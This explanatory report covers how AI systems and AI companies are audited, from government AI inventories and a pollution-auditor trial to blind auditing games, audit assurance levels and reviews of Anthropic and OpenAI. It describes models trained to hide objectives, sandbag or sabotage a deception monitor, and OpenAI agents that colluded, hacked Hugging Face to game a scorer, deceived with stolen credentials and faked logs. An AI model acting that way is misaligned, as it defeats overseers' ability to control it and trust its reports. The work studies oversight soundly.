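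The Small Business Administration's own public statements showed that its AI reporting was incomplete. Between 2021 and 2023 its officials believed that it had no AI uses to report, ExecutiveGov writes. But the agency had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in its loan programmes and to screen applications for pandemic relief, and in 2024 Senator Joni Ernst wrote to ask why it hadn't reported these uses. It published its first inventory in March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says officials couldn't determine why earlier inventories had never been published, and cited poor documentation and staff turnover.

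In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, journalist Zou (2026) ran a similar test on New York State's inventory, which is separate from the city's, by comparing it with state contracts and public statements. Only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies reported any AI that directly affects the public, listing 19 programs in total. Contract records showed that both the State Police and the state's homeland security agency used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats, but the inventory included only the homeland security agency's use. The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed two AI programs, but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud.

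An agency can leave a system off the list without breaking the rules. The state lets agencies ask to withhold an entry for privacy or safety reasons, and it hasn't said how many did. Agencies may also reasonably disagree about what "directly affects the public" means. The State Police, for instance, say they use Dataminr only for notifications, not for criminal investigations. But the head of the state's technology office told legislators that he, too, would guess the list was smaller than it should be.

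### Estimating what is missing from both lists

Zou's comparison found missing systems but couldn't show how many more there were. When two lists cover the same kind of thing, researchers can sometimes estimate the total, including items on neither list, from how much the lists overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

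Suppose a city's inventory lists 40 AI systems, its purchasing records show 30, and 12 appear in both. The inventory therefore contains 12 of the 30 purchased systems, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all the city's systems, then its 40 entries are 40% of the total, and the total is 100:

estimated total = (inventory × purchasing records) ÷ overlap = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

| | In purchasing records | Not in purchasing records | Total |
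|---|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Not in the inventory | 18 | 42 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 30 | 70 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 58 different systems, so the formula implies that another 42 are on neither.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system on one list is no more or less likely than any other system to be on the second. In practice, a large, expensive system will probably be on both because it is well known, while a cheap subscription may be on neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the city had 150 systems, independent lists of 40 and 30 would share about eight. If well-known systems raised the overlap to 12, the formula would give 100, and the city would miss a third of its systems.

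The estimate can also be too high. Purchasing records can't include software that an agency's own staff built, such as the New York child welfare model, whose entry names no vendor. Suppose a city has 50 purchased systems and 50 that its staff built, and the inventory lists 10 of the purchased systems and 30 of the staff-built ones because staff report their own work more readily. If purchasing records show 30 of the purchased systems, about six of those will also be in the inventory. The formula then gives 40 × 30 ÷ 6, or 200 systems, twice the true number.

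The auditor can fix this by estimating the purchased systems separately. The inventory lists 10 of them, the purchasing records list 30, and six appear in both, which gives the correct total of 50 (10 × 30 ÷ 6). For systems built in-house, the auditor needs a different second list, perhaps from the servers they run on.

Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If the inventory uses an agency's nickname for a system and the contract uses the vendor's product name, an auditor may count it as two systems. Missing three of the 12 matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 100 to 133. Even with independent lists and perfect matching, an overlap of only 12 leaves the estimate imprecise. The standard error is √(40 × 30 × 28 × 18 ÷ 12³), or about 19, so a rough 95% range runs from 63 to 137.

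Zou's findings can't go into the formula, because she was looking for notable omissions. An auditor would need to take every AI contract from a fixed period, or a random sample of them, and look up each one in the inventory.

An estimate of how many AI systems agencies have helps measure whether they use other governance tools. A federal policy from April 2025, which GAO describes in its 2025 report, requires US agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy any AI system with a high impact on, for example, people's privacy or access to services. If an agency has completed 20 assessments and its inventory lists 40 such systems, it appears to have assessed half of them, but if it has 100, it has assessed only a fifth. An agency can therefore make its record look better by leaving systems off the list, and unreported systems probably haven't been assessed either.

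## Experiments on auditors and on auditing tools

Even if an agency published an audit of every AI system it used, readers wouldn't know whether the audits were accurate. To measure how often auditors are wrong, researchers need to compare the auditors' reports with the right answer. They can repeat the auditors' measurements, or plant a flaw in a system and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it.

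### Auditing factories in Gujarat

A large experiment on auditors' honesty in the western Indian state of Gujarat concerned factory pollution rather than AI. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. On paper the rules were strict. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

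The price of audits was suspiciously low. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees to carry out. An auditor who took every sample at the usual price would often have lost money.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. A random draw moved 233 of them to a new system, the treatment, and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group. The new system differed in four ways:

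1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges took 20% of the readings again, without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

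Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of control plants. The auditors there didn't know that anyone would check their work.

For airborne particles, auditors in the control group reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. In the rechecks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Auditors had apparently been inventing readings that would comply without looking too good.

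Across all pollutants, the rechecks found 55.7% of the control group's readings within the limit, while the auditors had reported about 84.5%. The gap of 29 percentage points is the study's estimate of false reports of compliance. The treatment cut it by 23 points, or about 80%. Per 1,000 readings, the study's estimates imply roughly the following:

| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
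| Over the limit according to rechecks | 443 | 385 |
| Over the limit according to auditors | 155 | 331 |
| Violations missing from the audits | 288 | 54 |

If auditors never reported a violation where there was none, a "compliant" reading was correct about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one. Its likelihood ratio was about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one. The old system's ratio is close to the made-up figure of 1.58 for a company's own "yes" in the section on self-reports.

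Plants knew when the auditor would come but not when the recheckers would, so some may have run their filters only for the audit. This can't explain most of the gap, because plants in the treatment group also knew their audit dates, and the gap nearly disappeared in that group.

Audit firms that reported honestly when someone else assigned, paid and checked them were more lenient when the plant was their customer. By the second year, 15 of the 34 firms were working under both systems. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, readings from plants under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. The new system therefore did not simply attract more honest people.

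About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group, by 0.21 standard deviations. On one common measure of water pollution, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater gets no further treatment, where the legal limit is 30.

This estimate is less certain than the one for false reports, because a few control plants with extremely high pollution readings account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

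The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

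3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, writes that Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits on 23 January 2015, adopting random assignment and accuracy checks. Duflo and colleagues had measured results for only two years, and they warned that the benefits might fade later if, for example, recheckers began colluding with auditors.

### Four changes at once

Every plant in the treatment group got the same package of four changes, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. Separating the effects would have required giving different plants different combinations. Four changes make 16 combinations, but only 12 are possible, because auditors can't be paid for accuracy without rechecks. Dividing the 473 plants into 12 groups would have left about 39 in each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the changes separately.

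They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. If nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent them. If the plant still chooses its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with rechecks. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

There is tentative evidence about the individual parts of the treatment. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. The control group had no similar jump. But all the treatment plants switched on the same date, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. Rechecks may also have improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently been rechecked became more accurate in control plants, perhaps because they realised they could be rechecked there too.

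A reform that changed only who pays AI auditors therefore couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

### From chimneys to AI systems

The conflict of interest is the same when an AI company chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues knew of no third-party audit market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly. They caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but the same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so picking an AI auditor with a good reputation may not be enough if the contract rewards leniency.

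Rechecks are harder to carry over to AI audits. A pollutant has a unit, a standard sampling method and a legal limit, so two honest teams at the same chimney should get similar results. But equally honest auditors of Hallam's tenant-scoring software might test different applicants, define fairness differently, and report ratios of 0.75 and 0.85. Repeating the first team's test on the same data would catch invented results, but not a badly chosen test. The recheckers would also need a saved copy of the version the first team tested, because Hallam might have updated its model since.

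An AI auditor may also need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in cases like financial auditing, where auditors have to learn a client's books.

Even an accurate audit reduces harm only if someone acts on it. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of the plants at least once, so the plants had good reason to care what an auditor reported. Companies have much less reason to care if their regulator never uses its powers.

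### Looking for a flaw that someone planted

Even honest auditors can miss flaws, so researchers test auditors' skill with blind audits, also called auditing games. The researchers train a model to behave badly in a specific way, confirm that it does, and give it to auditors who know nothing about the training. They then compare the auditors' conclusions with the flaw they trained into the model.

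In an early experiment, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four human teams a language model that had been trained to hide its objective, which was to exploit errors in the scoring system used to train it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. In another experiment, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests just by sending prompts and reading the replies.

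Three successes out of four is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, even if the teams were a random sample of auditors. All four teams also examined the same model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research, points out that with so few models, a tool's success may depend more on how someone built the test model than on the tool itself.

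Software can repeat the exercise, unlike a human team that already knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent, a language model that can plan and use tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs. Another of their agents, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

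### Fifty-six altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to each display one of 14 behaviours. One version always flatters the user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which researchers had observed it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour when asked. Combining the 14 behaviours with every pairing of these methods produced 56 models.

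The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each model was audited 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 audits.

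Three of the tools bypass the usual exchange between a user and an assistant. In text completion, the model continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply. Each tool had a plain version, where the agent wrote every input itself, and an assisted version, where a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time.

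| What the agent could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the plain version of any of the three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse. One aimed to make the model more honest by altering its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. The success rate fell to 22.3% because the altered model's answers often included false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time on them.

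How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. With assisted text completion, the agent's success rate on the easiest group was 86.6%. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

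Someone who tested assisted text completion only on the easiest group would have concluded it was excellent. A developer can choose an easy test without meaning to, so a validation result needs a description of how the testers made their test cases.

### A tool alone and a tool in use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on each model and had a language model judge whether the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence in this test didn't help the agent, a difference they call the tool-to-agent gap.

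In two-thirds of the runs that offered the plain text completion tool, the agent never tried it. The assisted version reliably exposed certain behaviours in the models that had learned from documents, but the agent found them in only about 15% of runs with the plain version.

In other runs the tool distracted the agent. One set-up provided summaries from Petri, an automated testing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri. Agents with the summaries found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, while agents with only chat found it in 60. But Petri helped agents detect some other behaviours, such as a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, which they found in 41 runs, up from 17.

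The agents could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model became drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

The same problem could affect governance tools that people use. An engineer may never run a fairness toolkit, or may run it and misread the result. But AuditBench tested one software agent, and a more capable agent or a trained engineer might use the tools better.

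### Testing a toolkit on engineers

Berman and colleagues mostly found usability studies, which don't show whether people catch more problems with a tool than without it. A blind experiment could show this. Suppose Hallam recruits 40 engineers and gives each a copy of a tenant-scoring model with a planted bias against certain postcodes. Half of them, chosen at random, also get a fairness toolkit. Hallam can then compare how many engineers in each group find the bias.

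If 12 of the 20 engineers with the toolkit find the bias and 8 of the 20 without it do, the toolkit appears to raise the success rate from 40% to 60%. But with so few engineers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points, so the toolkit might even have lowered the success rate. Hallam would need about 95 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 20 points.

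That is expensive, and an engineer who has seen the answer can't take the same test again. Hallam could get more data per person by giving each engineer several models with different flaws. It should also include some models with no planted flaw, because an engineer who reports bias in every model will find every planted flaw.

### Counting false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. The rate of false alarms is therefore unknown. As with Workado's detector, the success rate alone isn't enough to judge how much weight a reported flaw deserves.

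Anthropic ran a smaller test of its pre-release audits on five versions of a Claude model (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Three were trained to sabotage work at Anthropic, and the other two had no sabotage training. When asked to repair a program that monitored AI systems for deception, one of the three disabled the detection and reported that it had fixed the problem.

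An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of five models. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

Guessing by coin toss would get all five models right one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the result comes from one auditor and five models. Bowman also co-authored the study and works for the company whose audits it tested. He didn't know the answers because the study was blind, but this is still first-party evidence under the definitions in the first section.

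The automated agent did much worse alone. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including statements that they intended sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The two sound models also misbehaved occasionally, which made the averages look alike. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour.

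An audit report that gives only averages could hide the same kind of evidence. The test also depended on which sound models the researchers chose. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have identified all three saboteurs if the sound models had behaved as well as the version of Claude that Anthropic sells.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The researchers add them through brief extra training on one narrow subject. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that the resulting changes in behaviour are "geometrically concentrated" in the model's weights, so an auditor who can compare the weights before and after this training can isolate them. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out, and auditors may have no earlier version without the flaw for comparison.

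An auditor in a blind experiment may also search harder than one in a real audit. The AuditBench agent was told to find a planted behaviour, so it had no reason to conclude that the model was fine. In a real audit, a tired team that finds nothing after a few days may decide that there is nothing to find. The saboteurs in Anthropic's test were even easier to catch, because nobody had trained them to conceal their sabotage.

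Many real flaws, however, are not hidden. Hallam's model may score tenants by postcode without having been trained to deny it, and simply comparing scores across postcodes would reveal the pattern. AuditBench may underestimate how well auditors find ordinary bias and error, and overestimate how well they would do with a capable model that has learned to deceive its testers. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their four ways of making a model best matches the difficulty of auditing future systems, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

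Experimenters can also plant clues by accident. After the first round of AuditBench, the team found that some models continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's answer, which happened in about 20% of the audit transcripts they sampled. An agent could have mistaken this oddity for the planted behaviour or taken it as a sign of tampering. The team traced the fault to bad training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false positives.

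An auditor's failure to find a planted flaw is easier to interpret than a success. If an auditor misses the flaw, that auditor's clean report on a similar system deserves little weight. Finding it shows that the method works on that kind of flaw, but the method may miss others.

Auditing agents have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Bricken and colleagues report that their agent found a "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic had described in its documentation for Claude 4. But nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so researchers can't directly calculate what share an auditor missed.

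Two teams working separately could use the method for incomplete inventories to estimate how many flaws they both missed. If one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so they have missed an estimated six. The estimate is probably too low, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is likely to be hard for the other.

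## Third-party audits of AI companies

The researchers in these experiments chose the models and planted the flaws, so they knew what there was to find. An auditor at a real AI company has to negotiate over what to examine, the company controls most of the evidence, and nobody has a list of the flaws to check the findings against.

Suppose that Brackley, a fictional developer of large language models, announces that last year "every release passed our safety evaluation". This is a self-report. An audit can provide stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on several choices about the audit.

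### From a claim to a finding

Brackley and the auditor first agree on which systems, risks and dates the audit covers. Brackley announced 12 models on its website last year, but its deployment log lists 31 because it also includes updates, previews for selected customers and models that only staff used. The claim may be true of the 12 announced models but not of all 31. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an audit report list whatever the auditors left out and why, including anything the company refused to show them.

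They also need criteria. A pass means little if Brackley set the pass mark after seeing the scores, so the auditor asks for the dated document that set the mark. The mark may also be too low. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results. But the field has no generally accepted criteria for the most capable models, so two competent auditors could judge the same release differently.

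The next thing to negotiate is access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send prompts to a model and read its replies, as a customer would. Gray-box access adds some internal material, such as samples of test logs, and white-box access covers everything, including the model's weights. The auditor should also be able to switch off Brackley's safety filters to see what the model would do if someone bypassed them. If Brackley withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as financial auditors do.

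Auditors don't have time to repeat every test, so they test a sample. As with Hallam's forms, the auditor should draw the sample from the deployment log, not from the folder of completed evaluations. Suppose three of the 31 releases never passed. If she picks eight releases at random, her chance of missing all three is (23 × 22 × 21) ÷ (31 × 30 × 29), or 39%. If she picks 16, it falls to 10%. A sample with no failures therefore can't quite prove that every release passed, though a single failure is enough to disprove it.

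For each release in the sample, the auditor compares the evaluation and launch dates, reruns some of the tests, and checks that the model Brackley tested is the one it released. She also asks the people who approved the launches whether anyone ever overrode a failed result.

Suppose seven of the eight releases passed before launch, and the eighth went live two days before its results arrived. The auditor can't confirm Brackley's claim, but she can report what she found in those eight releases, state how confident she is about the others, and recommend that the launch system block any model that hasn't passed.

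Brackley will probably see a draft before publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting the company correct factual errors and add evidence, and including its objections and the auditor's response in the final record. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If Brackley could veto publication, it could release only favourable reports, which would make each one weaker evidence.

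An auditor's conclusion about a model can also become misleading within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that auditors state which version and settings each conclusion applies to, and that the conclusion lapse when these change.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An auditor can do all of this correctly and still mislead people. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a company as if it were enough to judge the whole. It describes four ways this can happen:

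- Portfolio blindness. The auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system. Brackley's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal version with wider permissions is not.
- Configuration drift. The model stays the same but its surroundings change. Adding a web search tool or loosening a filter can make an old finding wrong.
- Safe components in an unsafe assembly. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, but carry it out when a program splits the job into many small steps.
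- Mismatched security boundaries. Brackley may protect its public service well and its research servers badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters.

The theft example is realistic, since thieves have taken AI research from at least two leading companies.

Brackley's claim could lead to the third error on this list. If its safety evaluation tests only the bare model, every release can pass while the product customers use, with its tools and memory, goes untested. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining the whole company, including its governance and computing hardware. Records of hardware use can reveal an undisclosed model, because a large training run uses a lot of computing power that the company then has to account for.

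### Four levels of assurance

Confidence in an audit should depend largely on how long it lasted and what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost | Expected to be ready |
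|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
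| 3, high | Several years | White-box access, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

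The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most at present. At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says. Brackley would give the auditor a written statement that every release had passed, an organisation chart and some documents, and she would spend a few weeks testing one system. She might discover that it can write working malware, or that Brackley's documents contradict its policy. But she would rely almost entirely on Brackley's statement for the other 30 releases.

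At level 2, the auditor reruns a sample of Brackley's own evaluations to see whether staff carried them out as described. She reads the release checklists and asks people in several departments how they make decisions in practice. She also compares statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models to check that they are the same model. These checks could expose a careless company, or one that reported only its best results, but probably not one that lied skilfully, because the auditor still assumes that her samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving her.

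The top two levels are meant to rule out deception. At level 3, auditors would stay for years, follow training runs and launches as they happened, and be paid by someone other than the company. At level 4, several independent teams would make unannounced visits and take hardware apart to look for tampering. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this with the verification of arms control treaties and suggests that it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Neither level was feasible in January 2026. The paper recommends level 1 for all general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

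Many of the people who wrote these proposals have a stake in auditing. The 48 authors include three employees of METR and staff of Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI. The paper counts a review by METR among the first level 1 audits. However, it also says that level 1 work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards, which could make level 1 audits harder to sell.

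### A review that changed an answer

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's review alongside the report, with another by its own staff.

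According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team received a draft of the risk report on 20 August and assessed the last version on 26 October. The team read the unredacted report, the internal review, samples of data from Anthropic's tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. It could also question staff in a shared chat channel. METR does not mention rerunning any of Anthropic's evaluations.

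METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had observed the model deliberately doing badly on a test. The answers were Anthropic's own claims, and METR tried to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. This is weak corroboration, because one employee knows only part of what a company does.

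In one of its answers, Anthropic indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before responding. This mattered because Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

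METR needed no special access to get this correction. It asked a follow-up question, and Anthropic was willing to look again. A company that wanted to hide the pressure could have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had trouble refuting it. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's report does not contain many honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence against deception, as expected at level 1.

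Anthropic also changed its report in response to other criticism. An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 are new.

METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in writing. It also thought Anthropic had given too much weight to auditing games like those in the previous section. Auditors had found planted behaviours that were broad and easy to trigger, which METR considered weak evidence that they would find a rare or subtle one. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. It judged those abilities partly from Anthropic's estimates of growth in the effective computing power behind Anthropic's models, which METR could not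 directly verify.

Anthropic had some control over what METR published. Under a mutual non-disclosure agreement, it reviewed METR's text before release but made no changes. It also redacted parts of its own report, mainly details of how it trains its models and filters their data. METR had read those passages and said publicly that the redactions were small, clearly marked and reasonable. This helps readers, who can't tell on their own whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a problem. But Anthropic hasn't published its answers to the checklist, so nobody else can check them.

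Without METR, the public would probably have read a more reassuring account of how Anthropic trained the model's reasoning. METR also asked Anthropic to explain in more detail how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. The final report describes the kind of evidence METR saw, but the figures remain secret.

METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and finds the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in places. Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions and listed the differences between them. In May, METR (2026) did the same for the section on models that automate AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. Publishing a review of each version lets readers see what changed after METR's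 first verdict.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two METR investigators found. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, those who joined most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

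OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and helped them talk to its staff. The investigators took no payment. Few outsiders have had such detailed evidence about how a company's internal models behave.

The investigators had very little time. The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, according to passages from the full report that readers quote in the comments under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The evidence proved insufficient, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days.

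OpenAI also set a narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to Greenblatt, the agreement also excluded the questions of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

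The investigators couldn't run the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could therefore study what the model had done but not how it would have behaved under different instructions.

To get through the transcripts in time, the team relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. This caused at least one problem, when the AI writing up an episode failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. A second AI analysis suggested that the first may have been too harsh. The investigators saw no evidence that the AI had understated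 the deception on purpose in either analysis.

Some of the transcripts were unreliable because agents had faked the recorded output of a command in more than 7% of them. All the fakes that the investigators saw were easy-to-notice trials, and they found no sign that agents had succeeded in altering the original records. But auditors usually treat logs as neutral evidence, and here the systems under investigation had tried to edit them.

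OpenAI could redact the outside report. In an opening statement reposted by the research blog beSpacific (2026), the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, 26 August. By Fortune's count, it runs to 37 pages and the outside report to 91. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. The outside report does quote it, so readers can judge the agents' motives for themselves.

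On other questions, the public has mainly OpenAI's account, which covers the period before the attack and the days after it, why the safeguards failed, and what OpenAI will change. The investigators did not see this account before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Customers still have to rely largely on OpenAI's word about whether it has fixed the problem.

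One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, since OpenAI could redact the text, refuse access next time and stop providing free computing power. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team come back for more data. The first reader is right about the incentives, and the experiment in Gujarat suggests they can matter a great deal. But the investigators took no fee, listed what they couldn't examine, and published findings that embarrassed the company. Their report is strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but hardly any evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, which they had no permission to assess.

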